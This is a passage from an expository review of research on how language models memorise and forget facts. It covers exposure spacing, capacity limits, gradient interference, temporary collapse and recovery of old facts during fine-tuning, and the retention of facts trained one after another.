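It also helps explain the effect of batch size. When the OLMo researchers cut the batch from 2,048 texts to 128, the zero point for identical passages and verbatim tests fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. But each update then covered only a sixteenth as much text, so the drop in steps was smaller, from 25,000 to about 11,000. A large batch therefore helps mostly because fewer updates separate two mentions of the same fact. The search experiment supports this, because varying the batch from half to four times the normal size barely changed the share of the gain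 that survived at a given Λ.

A larger model learns more from each exposure but doesn't seem to keep a larger share of it. At the same learning rate, OLMo's 7-billion-weight model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-weight one. But their decay constants on verbatim tests of identical passages were nearly the same, at 0.25 and 0.24. In the search experiment, two exposures to each pair among 8 million pages raised the log-probability of the right code by 1.5 in the smallest model and by 5.5 in the largest. After the same amount of further training, the 0.6-billion-weight model kept 67–72% of its gain and the 4-billion-weight model kept 65–66%.

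Repetition can partly make up for a model's small size. After 16 exposures to each pair, the smallest search model gave the right page first for 67.4% of the queries it had trained on, compared with 64.3% for the largest model after two exposures. The extra repetition made the smallest model's answers worse on queries it had not seen.

OLMo learned no more from each exposure to an invented passage after pretraining on 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion. The researchers suggest that more data helps mainly because it repeats more facts often enough for the gains to accumulate.

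### When in training the exposures come

If later updates gradually erase a fact, how well a model remembers it should depend on when it appeared in training. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hubble* by inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They randomly chose how many times each text would appear, up to 256.

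Texts that appeared only in the first quarter of a 100-billion-token training run left no measurable memory in the finished 1-billion-weight model, although the model had memorised some of them during training. Texts confined to the last quarter left a stronger memory than those spread over the whole run. In the OLMo experiment, the gain from an exposure was estimated to fade to zero after 13 to 52 billion tokens in a model of this size that had already trained on about 500 billion. The two results are consistent, because the early texts were followed by 75 billion tokens of other training. The experiments used different learning rates and batch sizes, so a closer comparison isn't possible.

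Wei and colleagues also found that a text with the same number of copies left a weaker memory when the training set had 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. This fits the threshold account, because the copies were about five times further apart in the larger set. But their share of the data was also a fifth as large, so the result can't show whether the spacing or the share mattered.

The very end of training isn't necessarily the best place for a fact either, because the learning rate is low and the model learns little from each exposure. The search researchers compared two runs in which the total learning rate after certain exposures was the same. Exposures at 79% of the highest rate raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, and those at 35% raised it by 0.3.

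*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to find the best position for data in training. The method measures how well a finished model predicts each batch from its own training, and plots this against when the batch appeared. Placing the best data where retention was highest worked better than placing it at the end. The researchers could largely predict the curve from the settings of AdamW, the usual optimizer. AdamW shrinks the weights slightly at each step, which gradually discounts old updates. This shrinking can't be the only cause of forgetting, because the search researchers switched it off and their models still forgot. They attribute the loss to interference from later updates to the same weights.

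### Forgetting or lack of room

Models may also fail to learn rare facts for a reason that has little to do with fading. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, argue that a model has limited capacity and that training allocates it where it lowers the loss most. If biographies make up only a small share of the data, ordinary web text may lower the loss more per bit of capacity, and the model will learn almost none of the biographies.

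One study trained models with 70 million weights on web text mixed with invented biographies of 320,000 people. When the biographies made up 25% of the data or less, the models recalled almost nothing from them. Above 30%, accuracy rose. A 410-million-weight model trained with a larger set of biographies went from near zero at 30% to 80% at 40%, and similar jumps occurred in models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Longer training barely helped. With biographies at 20% of the data, the smallest model saw each person about 3,000 times over 512 billion tokens and still scored near zero.

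Both accounts predict that more training at the same rate will fail, but the gap between exposures here was only about 170 million tokens, less than 1/70 of the lowest zero point for the 1-billion-weight OLMo model. Limited capacity can explain the result, but fading gains can't unless very small models forget far faster than that model.

The search experiment suggests that the models were not running out of room. It compared pairs from a set of 8 million pages with pairs from a set of 32 million, choosing pairs that had the same amount of training after them. Quadrupling the number of pages should have left less room for each pair if room were short, but the gain on the first token of the code was about the same, and if anything slightly higher. The raw comparison showed a loss only because the larger set took longer to train on, which gave the models more time to forget.

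These findings can both be right. The search models did not have to divide their capacity between page codes and general text, and the 4-billion-weight one had stored only about 0.66 bits per weight, well below the estimate the search researchers cite of 2 bits per weight for invented facts that a model has seen 1,000 times. They don't rule out a capacity limit with more pages. For a large model and a modest number of new facts, fading seems the more likely problem. A small model that trains on a broad mixture may never use any of its capacity for the facts.

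### The plateau before a model learns individual facts

In the OLMo experiment, the log-probability rose immediately after the first exposure. A model that starts from random weights behaves differently. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models, typically with 44 million weights, on invented biographies that gave each person's birthplace, university, employer and three other details. They reworded the biographies every time and tested the models on wordings not used for that person in training.

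Learning went through three phases. In the first, which was very short, the model learned how common each answer was. It would have learned that people come from towns, and which towns come up most, without connecting any of them to Torvane. In the second, its loss plateaued at the level achievable from these overall frequencies alone. It began to learn who came from where only in the third phase. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

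During the plateau, the model's attention layers were learning to carry information from the person's name to the position where the model predicts the birthplace. Until they could do this, the error on "Tromsø" produced little useful correction in the part of the network that processes "Ilse Torvane". Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training a new model from scratch with attention patterns copied from a model further along in training. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

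The plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the data more often than others, because the frequent ones gave the model enough practice to form these patterns. But the model then took longer to learn about the rarest people. Zucchet and colleagues shortened the plateau without this delay by training on a small group of people first and then on everyone.

Something similar may explain an older result about repetition. In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, on 23 kinds of facts, such as people's native languages and the makers of products. Each kind included 10,000 facts, each worded five ways. The researchers trained the models on one kind at a time, tested them on every kind after each stage, and repeated the cycle many times.

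Models that started from random weights forgot most of each kind of fact as soon as they moved on to another. Their accuracy on the earlier kind often fell to zero, and repeating the cycle hardly helped. Any accuracy that remained mostly reflected how similar the answers to the new facts were to the old answers. Pretrained models of the same design also forgot at first, but they kept more with every cycle and eventually retained all 23 kinds. This happened faster in models with longer pretraining.

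Cao and colleagues did not establish what pretraining had changed. The pretrained models may already have had the attention patterns for recalling facts, so that each repetition could go toward storing the facts themselves. This would also fit the OLMo finding that the gain per exposure did not increase further with pretraining beyond 170 billion tokens, since the model would have formed those patterns long before then.

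## How learning one fact changes the answers to others

A model gradually loses a fact between exposures because later training changes the weights that store it. Some new facts do far more damage to old answers than others. How much a new fact changes an old answer depends on how similarly the model represents the two, and on whether the new facts all shift the model's answers in the same direction.

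### Interference in a single matrix

An associative memory is the simplest model that shows the effect. It stores many pairs of vectors in one matrix, W. Given a key k, it returns the hidden state

h = Wk

and a final layer turns h into a score for each possible answer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, and *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) both model the storage of facts this way.

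Suppose the old fact, a, is that Ilse Torvane comes from Tromsø. The new fact, b, is that another invented person, Davi Moura, comes from Recife in Brazil. Their keys, kₐ and k_b, both have length 1. The vector δ_b is the gradient of the loss on the new fact with respect to its hidden state, so moving the state against δ_b makes "Recife" more probable. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is the product δ_b k_bᵀ, and one update with learning rate η is

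W ← W − η δ_b k_bᵀ

Torvane's key stays the same, but her hidden state is Wkₐ, so it changes by

Δhₐ = −η (k_b · kₐ) δ_b

The dot product k_b · kₐ is the overlap of the two keys, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Moura's key overlaps fully with itself, so his state moves by −η δ_b. If Torvane's key overlaps with his by 0.1, her state moves a tenth as far, in the direction that favours Recife.

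In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) derived the same kind of update and tested it in Qwen 2.5, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion weights. They taught it the countries of 10,000 invented places. Some places had random identifiers for names, and others had blends of real names, such as "Bergadena". Before training, the hidden states of the random identifiers had an average cosine similarity (the overlap after scaling both vectors to length 1) of 0.45 with those of real cities, and the blends had 0.71. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by 2.1 percentage points after training on the identifiers and by 10.3 after training on the blends. Two other kinds of name fell between these on both measures, and the kind more similar to real cities caused the larger drop.

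A real network has many matrices, and its keys change during training. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, give a more general formula that replaces the overlap of keys with the overlap of gradients:

Δf_A = −K_AB (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B

Here Δf_A is the change in the model's outputs on old material, and r_B is its error on the new material before training. K_AB measures how much the weight changes that alter each new output would also alter each old one. K_BB measures the same effect among the new outputs, and λ is the strength of any penalty for changing the weights. The formula is exact when training changes only a final linear layer. In small image classifiers, it predicted the direction of the change almost perfectly, and one to six directions accounted for 50–90% of the forgetting. Hidekel and Raviv did not test language models, where the formula would be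 approximate and become less accurate as the weights move.

### A thousand new facts at once

Even a small overlap between two keys can matter if many new facts shift an answer in the same direction. Suppose a model trains on the hometowns of 1,000 new people, all from Brazil. Every training sentence has the form "X comes from", so each new key shares a component with Torvane's that contributes 0.1 to their overlap. The rest of each key is random. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by 1/√4,096, or 1/64, and the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative.

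To keep the arithmetic simple, let every error δ have length 1, let η be 1, and add up the updates from one pass. The errors agree, because the model had spread its guesses over the whole world and every correction favours Brazilian towns. The total push on Torvane's hidden state then has two parts:

shared component: 1,000 × 0.1 = 100

random overlaps: √1,000 × 1/64 ≈ 0.5

The shared contributions all have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of facts. The random ones mostly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of that number.

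The shared push is also 100 times larger than the push each new fact gives its own state, which is one unit. The model therefore learns that people come from Brazil long before it learns which person comes from which town, and in the meantime it starts to place Torvane in Brazil.

If the new hometowns were scattered around the world, the errors would point in different directions, and the shared component would contribute about √1,000 × 0.1, or 3 units, instead of 100. These totals apply to the start of training, since the errors shrink as the model learns.

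A push of 100 units would change the model's answer about Torvane, but it would hardly affect how her state differs from those of other people the model already knew. Their keys share a component with hers, so the push moves all their states together and preserves whatever distinguished Tromsø from their hometowns.

### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit and colleagues designed their experiment, in which old facts disappeared and then partly came back, to study this kind of shift. They used templates to write biographies of invented people, with six details for each person, such as birthplace, employer and field of study. For each detail, they randomly split the possible answers in half, using one half for the 2,000 people in set A and the other for the 2,000 in set B.

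Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on both sets until it recalled every fact. They then fine-tuned it on 500 new people without replay, meaning they mixed in none of the old biographies. In one run, the new people (set C) had answers from both halves. In another, the new people (set B′) had answers only from the half that B used.

Training on C slowly and steadily reduced recall of both A and B. Training on B′ had little effect on recall of B at first, but recall of A collapsed well before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then slowly declined again.

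The main transformer had attention layers but no feed-forward layers, and its recall of A fell to 12%. A version with both kinds of layer, which is closer to ordinary language models, lost less of A. Its recall fell to 53% by step 30, rose back to 93%, and later declined to 75%. When Palit and colleagues trained this version on C instead, it still recalled 94% of the old facts after 1,000 steps.

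Even when the main transformer answered only 12% of A's questions correctly, it ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half for 86% of those questions. If Torvane had been in A, the model would probably have named a town from B's half but still ranked Tromsø above every other town in A's half.

### Why the old facts come back

To find the cause, Palit and colleagues built a small associative memory with keys of the form

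kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

where μ is a direction that all keys share and eᵢ is a random direction for each fact. Any two keys overlap by about α, which they usually set at 0.5. The memory multiplies the key by a first matrix to get the hidden state h, and then normalises it: it divides h by its length and multiplies by √d, where d is the number of dimensions. Every state then has the same length. A second matrix turns the normalised state into scores for 32 possible answers, split into two halves as in the biographies.

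This memory went through the same three phases. At the start of fine-tuning, the hidden state of every old fact moves at approximately the same velocity:

dhₐ/dt = −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error on the new facts. This is the shared push from the worked example, averaged over the new facts instead of summed. It points toward the half that contains the new answers, because the model initially spreads its guesses for unfamiliar people over both halves.

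Normalisation can later reverse the shift. Since it fixes the length of every state, a larger common shift shrinks the individual part that distinguishes one fact from another. If the shift is at right angles to the individual part and equally long, the individual part ends up with 1/√2, or about 71%, of the fixed length. In the simulations, the old facts' individual parts shrank by about a third.

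At first, this shrinking also helps the model predict the new facts, because their individual parts point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, their individual parts point to the right answers, and the common shift interferes with predicting them. Gradient descent then reduces the shift for every key that shares μ, old or new.

Palit and colleagues express this in an equation for s, the length of the common shift:

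ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here σ is the length of a new fact's individual part. The shared margin, γ_sh, measures how strongly the shared direction favours the right answers to the new facts over the model's current predictions. The individual margin, γ_ind, measures the same thing for the individual parts.

The term σγ_sh makes the shift grow as long as moving probability toward the new half improves the predictions. The term soon becomes small, because the shared direction can move probability from one half to the other but can't distinguish the right answer from the others within a half.

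The term −sγ_ind controls the size of the shift. While the model is confidently wrong about the new facts, γ_ind is negative, so the term is positive and the shift grows. The factor s makes this growth reinforce itself while the shift is still small. When the individual parts start to favour the right answers, γ_ind becomes positive and the term shrinks the shift. The factor α sets the speed of both growth and shrinkage, so keys with more in common move faster. The denominator slows both when the hidden states are long.

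The equation assumes that s and σ are the same for all the new facts. A fuller version doesn't make this assumption and uses margins the researchers measured during training. It matched the length of the shift to within 1% of its range.

Palit and colleagues also changed the three ingredients one at a time.

| Change to the memory | Recall of set A during fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | Collapse, partial recovery, slow erosion |
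| Less shared structure in the keys | Slower collapse, and only gradual forgetting when the keys share nothing |
| New answers from both halves | Gradual forgetting |
| No normalisation | Collapse without recovery |

When the new answers came from both halves, the old states still moved together almost as far, but the movement favoured the answers in B's half only a tenth as strongly, so the model replaced few of A's answers with them. Without normalisation, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_sh, which has no term that shrinks the shift once the model has learned the new facts. Replacing normalisation with a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, also prevented recovery.

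The transformer's timing fits this explanation. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size, recall of A reached its lowest point anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but at each low point the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts. The recovery therefore seems to depend on learning the new facts rather than on the number of updates. The threshold is not universal, because with 125 new people instead of 500, the model had learned 89% of the new facts at the low point. In the associative memory, the shift peaked when γ_ind turned positive, regardless of the number of new facts.

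The recovery is incomplete even in the associative memory. Both margins approach zero as the model learns the new facts, so the force that reduces the shift fades before the shift is gone. The second matrix also learns to favor the new answers, and nothing reverses this. When Palit and colleagues froze that matrix, accuracy on A recovered to 61% instead of 56%.

### The erosion that remains

The random overlaps, which added up to only half a unit in the worked example, cause a slower kind of forgetting. They move each old fact in its own direction, so they change what distinguishes Torvane from everyone else. Unlike the common shift, this movement is not pulled back, so it accumulates for as long as the new facts produce errors.

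The changes in the associative memory's answers were partly systematic. When it answered a question about A wrongly, it gave the answer from the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer from a randomly chosen new fact. For a question about Torvane, the wrong answer might be the hometown of a new person with a similar name.

Palit and colleagues separated the two kinds of forgetting by removing the part of the weight change that acted on the shared direction μ. At the low point, removing it raised the memory's accuracy on A from 17% to 100%, so the collapse had hidden the facts without erasing them. After about 1,000 steps, removing it raised accuracy from 55% to 91%, and the missing 9 points came from fact-specific erosion.

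They similarly subtracted the average change in the transformer's answer scores across all of A's facts about the same attribute. This eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. Keeping only the average change also produced a collapse, but a shallower one than in the actual model. The common shift had left many old answers scoring only slightly above their competitors, and fact-specific changes then dropped them below.

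The erosion occurs even when the collapse is prevented. In another run of the associative memory, the researchers removed the shared component from every update during training. Recall of A never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45%, compared with 51% in an ordinary run. A method that keeps old answers intact early in fine-tuning may therefore not help preserve them in the long run.

A model tested during the collapse may fail on facts that it would recover with further training on the same new data. Palit and colleagues call only the erosion catastrophic, though the collapse also fits the usual definition.

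In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar division with grammar instead of facts. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in the text they generated, but for much longer they could still interpret those rules in a prompt and continue the text correctly.

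The learning rate affected each loss differently. The experiments used the Adam optimizer, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. A weight that always moves in the same direction travels about ηt in t steps, while one whose direction varies at random travels only about η√t. Covering a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps in the first case and (D/η)² in the second. Tripling the learning rate should let a weight cover the same distance in a third of the steps if its direction is constant, and in a ninth if its direction is random.

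Across three learning rates, the models stopped producing the missing rules at the pace expected from a steady push, and lost the ability to interpret them at the slower pace expected from random drift. When Luo and colleagues changed the training loss so that it no longer lowered the probability of continuations that were already improbable, the models lost the ability to interpret the rules at the same slow pace.

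These results support two separate processes, but they differ from Palit and colleagues' results in two ways. First, Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to noise in the updates, while in the associative memory old facts drifted toward the answers of similar new ones. Both causes could contribute in a real model. Second, the missing grammar rules never came back on their own, although the transformers had normalisation layers. Normalisation reverses a shift only when that improves predictions on the new data, and here the new data never used the missing rules.

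### Old facts in a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues controlled both the facts and their answers in the biography experiment. They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about 1 billion weights. In this model, the keys' shared structure came from ordinary text. The old facts were 422 real-world associations, such as companies' headquarters and people's citizenship, and the model recalled 87% of them before fine-tuning.

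They fine-tuned the model on two kinds of new facts in separate runs, again without replay. One kind gave invented people randomly chosen employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. The other named the manufacturers of real products that the model did not know about. In both cases, no new answer began with the same token as an old answer.

Recall of the old facts rose to about 93% over the first 25 to 30 steps, then began to fall. The gains all came from questions where the model already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers, but ranked a continuation that wasn't an answer even higher. Training on factual statements corrected this.

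With the invented people, recall of old facts fell to 28% by step 80, when the model could recall only 3% of the new ones. Recall of the old facts partly recovered as the model learned the new ones, then fell again. It fell further and stayed low for longer with 1,000 invented people than with 250. With the real products, recall fell less sharply but kept declining, even after the model had learned every new fact.

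Palit and colleagues attribute this difference to what the subjects reveal about their answers. An invented name gives no hint of a person's employer, so once the model has shifted toward the new answers, it has to learn each one individually. A product's name often hints at its maker, as when a name that sounds like a car suggests a carmaker. The shared direction therefore keeps helping the model choose among the new answers, and training never undoes the shift. If they are right, the patterns that help a model generalise to new facts can also keep it from recalling old ones.

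The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. One set of facts was about people and the other about products, and the sets also differed in their number of facts and possible answers. A better test would use the same subjects in both runs and shuffle the answers in one.

After 400 steps, the model trained on 250 invented people had regained some of the old facts it lost, but its recall of all the old facts was still only 38%. The model trained on products had regained none of the facts it lost, yet it recalled 55%.

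Palit and colleagues then tested whether the common shift caused the loss. Every matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. The largest piece is called the top singular component. If many new facts share part of their keys and have similar errors, their updates add up mostly to one such piece, which should be the largest. Without changing the training run, the researchers subtracted the largest piece from the total change in each of 112 weight matrices and retested the model. As a control, they subtracted a random piece of the same size.

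| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, top piece removed | Old facts, random piece removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, top piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

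At step 400, removing the top piece restored about two-thirds of the lost accuracy for the model trained on invented people, and three-quarters for the one trained on products. Most of the missing facts were therefore still in the weights, including those the model had shown no sign of recovering.

The random control is weak evidence by itself. As the worked example shows, a random direction hardly overlaps with any key, so subtracting it should barely change the answers. The control therefore can't rule out that removing any large part of the training would help simply by undoing some of it.

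Comparing the edited and unedited models at equal accuracy on the new facts is more convincing. At 34% accuracy on the new facts about products, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts, while the unedited model recalled 73% when it first reached that accuracy. The edited model's advantage was 7 percentage points at both 21% and 66% accuracy on the new facts. The edit therefore did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training, but it removed too much of the new knowledge to be practical.

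*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports an earlier result of this kind. In one example, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on mathematics problems with LoRA, then scaled down the largest new singular direction in each weight matrix. This cut forgetting by 33.3% and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. The researchers measured forgetting of general language modelling rather than of particular facts, but much of it again came from a few directions that contributed little to accuracy on the new task.

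### How far the explanation extends

Palit and colleagues describe their associative memory as deliberately extreme. All its keys share the same component, and half of the possible answers never appear in the new data. They expect recovery to be weaker with real data, though they think the collapse may be more general. They also tested only one pretrained model, which is small by current standards.

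Larger models do show a shift that is shared across unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights after fine-tuning on narrow topics, including sets of false facts. The researchers ran random web text through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in the hidden states of the first few tokens. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's hidden states as it wrote made it produce text resembling the fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated requests.

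Removing the shift made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text, as one would expect if the shift interferes with older abilities. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly prevented the shift. The experiment did not track recall of old facts over time, so it can't show whether the shift hides those facts or later fades. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) also reports that newly learned texts affect a model's responses in unrelated contexts.

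Kaplan and colleagues' results fit the common shift less well. As Qwen 2.5 learned the invented places with blended names, the hidden states of places it already knew moved relative to one another rather than only shifting together, which looks more like fact-specific erosion. The associative memory would predict this erosion because the new answers were countries that were also answers to old questions, as in set C. The training data also included facts the model already knew, which would have held back a common shift.

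In another test by Kaplan and colleagues, replacing country names with random labels hardly changed forgetting after a million new facts (41 percentage points with the labels and 38 with real countries). This is harder to reconcile with Palit and colleagues' experiments, where new answers that the old facts never used made a large difference. Timing may explain the discrepancy, because Kaplan and colleagues report accuracy after training, when a temporary collapse could already have passed. Tracking accuracy on old facts throughout training with both kinds of answer, and without known facts in the training mixture, would settle the question.

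## What survives when facts are written one after another

Palit and colleagues added hundreds of new facts in one run of fine-tuning. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* describes what happens to earlier facts when each new fact gets its own round of training. Researchers at Baseten trained Qwen3 models, mostly the 4-billion-weight version, on invented facts, one after another, then questioned the models about the earlier ones.

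### Five questions about one fact

Each fact is a single sentence, and most contradict something familiar. One is that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model can't guess this from general knowledge, because ordinary metals melt when heated. One language model wrote the facts and training texts, and a model from a different family wrote five kinds of question about each fact. The researchers kept only the questions the untrained model got wrong.

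| Kind of question | Question about Zorvathine | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is unusual about how it reacts to temperature? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it when it gets colder than −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How could someone turn a solid piece into liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Could a solid container made of it hold liquid nitrogen? | No, the cold would melt it |
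| Counterfactual | Does cooling make it melt or freeze? | Melt |

The researchers graded every answer in two ways. Strict grading requires the conclusion the question asks for, while lenient grading also accepts a statement that implies it. For example, a model asked how to liquefy Zorvathine might reply only that the metal melts below −10 °C. That answer passes lenient grading but fails strict grading. A large gap between the two scores means the model often recites a fact without applying it.

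The original model answered 4% of the questions correctly without the fact and 91% (under lenient grading) with the fact in its prompt. A 4-billion-weight model can therefore answer these questions when given the fact, so their difficulty doesn't explain a very low score after training.

### Twenty facts in sequence

For each fact, the researchers trained a new pair of LoRA matrices for 192 steps, merged them into the model's weights and moved on to the next fact. They compared five training methods, with three runs of twenty facts per method.

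The simplest method repeated the fact's sentence almost unchanged. Varied restatement used paraphrases, questions with answers, worked consequences and contrasts with the familiar rule. The other three methods were forms of context distillation, in which a "teacher" copy of the model has the fact in its prompt and a "student" copy does not. Training adjusts the student until its next-token probabilities match the teacher's. In offline distillation the teacher writes the practice texts once, before training, while in online distillation the student writes them as it learns.

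After training on the twentieth fact, strict accuracy on the earlier facts was 1% with repeated statements, 46% with varied restatement, 14% with offline distillation, and 27–32% with the two online versions of distillation. These scores exclude the counterfactual questions. The model trained on repeated statements had learned the facts, since it answered 65% of the questions correctly before it was trained on any later facts.

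The distillation scores are hard to interpret because, by the end, 35–46% of those models' outputs had degenerated into loops. This seems to have happened because the teacher for each new fact was the latest version of the model, so errors accumulated from one fact to the next. In a separate experiment with its own questions and training budget, distilling from the latest version gave 21% retention and lowered accuracy on general tests by 31 points. When the original model was always the teacher, retention was 54% and accuracy on general tests did not fall.

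On a second set of facts, accuracy with repeated statements dropped to 2% after five facts. With varied restatements, accuracy fell more slowly and levelled off at 25–28% after a hundred facts. In one of these long runs, the researchers distilled everything taught so far into a fresh copy of the original model every twenty facts. This restored much of the model's general ability but did not improve retention, which was 25% at the end, compared with 28% without distillation.

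The second set also included some neutral facts, which fit ordinary expectations. The researchers had predicted that the model would forget facts contradicting its prior knowledge faster, but after twenty facts, its retention of them was 12 points higher than its retention of the neutral ones. They suggest that there is less interference between a strange fact and later ones. However, the two groups had different questions, and the researchers had not matched their difficulty.

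*MedKIT* (2026) reports that continued training on successive batches of medical facts eroded earlier ones, as happened with the invented metals. Retrieval remained stable, but no method in the comparison both integrated new facts well and retained old ones reliably.

### How the later facts are trained

Each of these runs used one method for all its facts, so it is unclear why varied restatement helped. It may store a fact more durably, or training on varied texts about later facts may do less damage to those the model has already learned.

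To separate the two possibilities, the Baseten researchers stored 24 new facts with each method and then trained the same ten later facts with each method, which gave four combinations. They counted only the questions that the model answered correctly right after the facts were stored, whichever method was used. The table shows how many of those questions it still answered correctly after the later training.

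| How the earlier fact was trained | Later facts trained by repeated statements | Later facts trained by varied restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied restatement | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Changing how the later facts were trained changed retention by 37.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Changing how the earlier fact was trained changed it by only 2.4 points, slightly in favour of repeated statements, with an interval that included zero. A fact learned from one repeated sentence therefore seems to last about as well as one learned from varied texts. However, the comparison leaves out questions that repeated statements never taught the model to answer, and varied restatement has its advantage on those questions.

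In a smaller experiment with five stored facts and fifteen later ones, retention fell by 37.0 points when the later facts came as repeated statements and by 6.7 points when they came as varied restatements. It changed by about 2 points in either direction under the two kinds of distillation.

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes using stories and reasoning exercises to teach a model new facts in five successive batches, without a sharp drop in performance on the earlier batches. It doesn't separate the effect of the later batches from that of the earlier ones.

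In another Baseten test, a model trained on a single repeated sentence answered every question about other facts with that sentence. Repeated statements apparently do so much harm because hundreds of updates on one sentence teach the model to produce it whatever the question. This resembles the common shift that Palit and colleagues found.

To test whether overlapping gradients cause the damage, the researchers used the gradient of the loss on earlier facts to predict how the next update would affect them. The predictions correlated with the immediate effect at 0.795, but with forgetting by the end of the sequence at −0.258. They then removed the part of each update predicted to harm the earlier facts. Retention improved by 1.4 points, no more than when they removed a random part of the same size. This test covered only five stored facts, but it suggests that a formula for the effect of one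 update poorly predicts the combined effect of thousands.

### How much of the loss is general damage

A model that has become worse at answering questions in general will also do worse on old facts, even if it has kept them. The researchers matched the number of training steps between methods but not the size of the weight changes, so varied restatement might do less harm just because it changes the weights less.

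This is a serious problem for the crossed experiment. When the later facts were trained by repeated statements, the model's accuracy with the relevant fact in its prompt was 45.5 points lower than when they were trained by varied restatement. That gap is larger than the 37.6-point difference in retention, so general damage might explain the entire retention difference.

Two checks count against the simplest version of this explanation. Excluding every question on which any model got stuck in a loop reduced the retention difference only to 36.8 points. In the earlier sequence of twenty facts, cutting the training from 192 steps per fact to 24 left the model scoring 54% on general tests, compared with 3–37% after the full training and about 80% before any training. With the shorter training, it still retained only 6% of what it had learned from repeated statements.

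A third result, however, shows that repetition alone can't account for the collapse. The researchers used the same training texts but added a penalty for changing the model's next-token probabilities too much while it learned each repeated statement. At the strongest setting they report, the drop in general test scores shrank from 66 points to 5, and retention rose from 1% to 36%. The penalty also made the model learn less, with 49% accuracy right after training, and it did not consistently bring the model's predictions closer to the original's.

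Varied restatement also did some general damage. Over twenty facts, mean accuracy on general benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Accuracy on application and composition questions about fresh facts in the prompt fell less, from 83.3% to 73.9%, which is too small a drop to explain most of the loss of trained facts. When the researchers put the old statements back in the prompt, the model correctly answered 77.4% of such questions about them. It could still do the reasoning, but this result can't show whether the weights still held the facts, since a model that had never trained on them could read them from the prompt just as well.

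### What remains of a forgotten fact

To look for the facts in the weights, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each original statement. They calculated what share of the gain in log-probability remained at the end of the twenty-fact sequence, as the OLMo researchers had done for their invented passages.

In the three runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases, and in those cases it had kept a median of 69% of the gain. Statements the model had never trained on also became somewhat more probable, presumably because they resembled the trained statements in style. Correcting for this lowers the median to 57%. With varied restatement, the median was 79% before the correction and 67% after it, but these figures are based on only three facts, because the model could usually still answer at least one question about a fact.

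The model therefore had not returned to its state before training. But retaining part of the gain in log-probability doesn't show that anyone could recover the answer. Because the scale is logarithmic, a statement can keep a large share of the gain and still become much less probable. Suppose training raises a statement's log-probability from −45 to −5. If 69% of the gain remains, the log-probability is −17.4, and the statement is about 240,000 times less probable than it was just after training.

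The measure also covers the whole sentence, so the surviving gain for Zorvathine might come mostly from "is a metal that melts", and the model might no longer assign a higher probability to "cooled below" than to "heated above". Comparing the true statement with one that differs only in those words would test more directly whether the model still has the fact.

Of the 327 wrong answers in the 54 cases, 225 (68.8%) contained material from a fact taught later. The paper's main text attributes this material to the newest fact, but the appendix with the counts says only that it came from a later one, which is the safer reading. For varied restatement the figure was 1%, again based on only three facts.

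The researchers conclude that the earlier facts stay in the weights, but questions that used to lead to them now lead to later facts. The model's use of later facts to answer these questions shows that later facts interfere, but it can't establish that the earlier facts survive, because a model with no trace of Zorvathine might also answer with whatever it had learned most recently.

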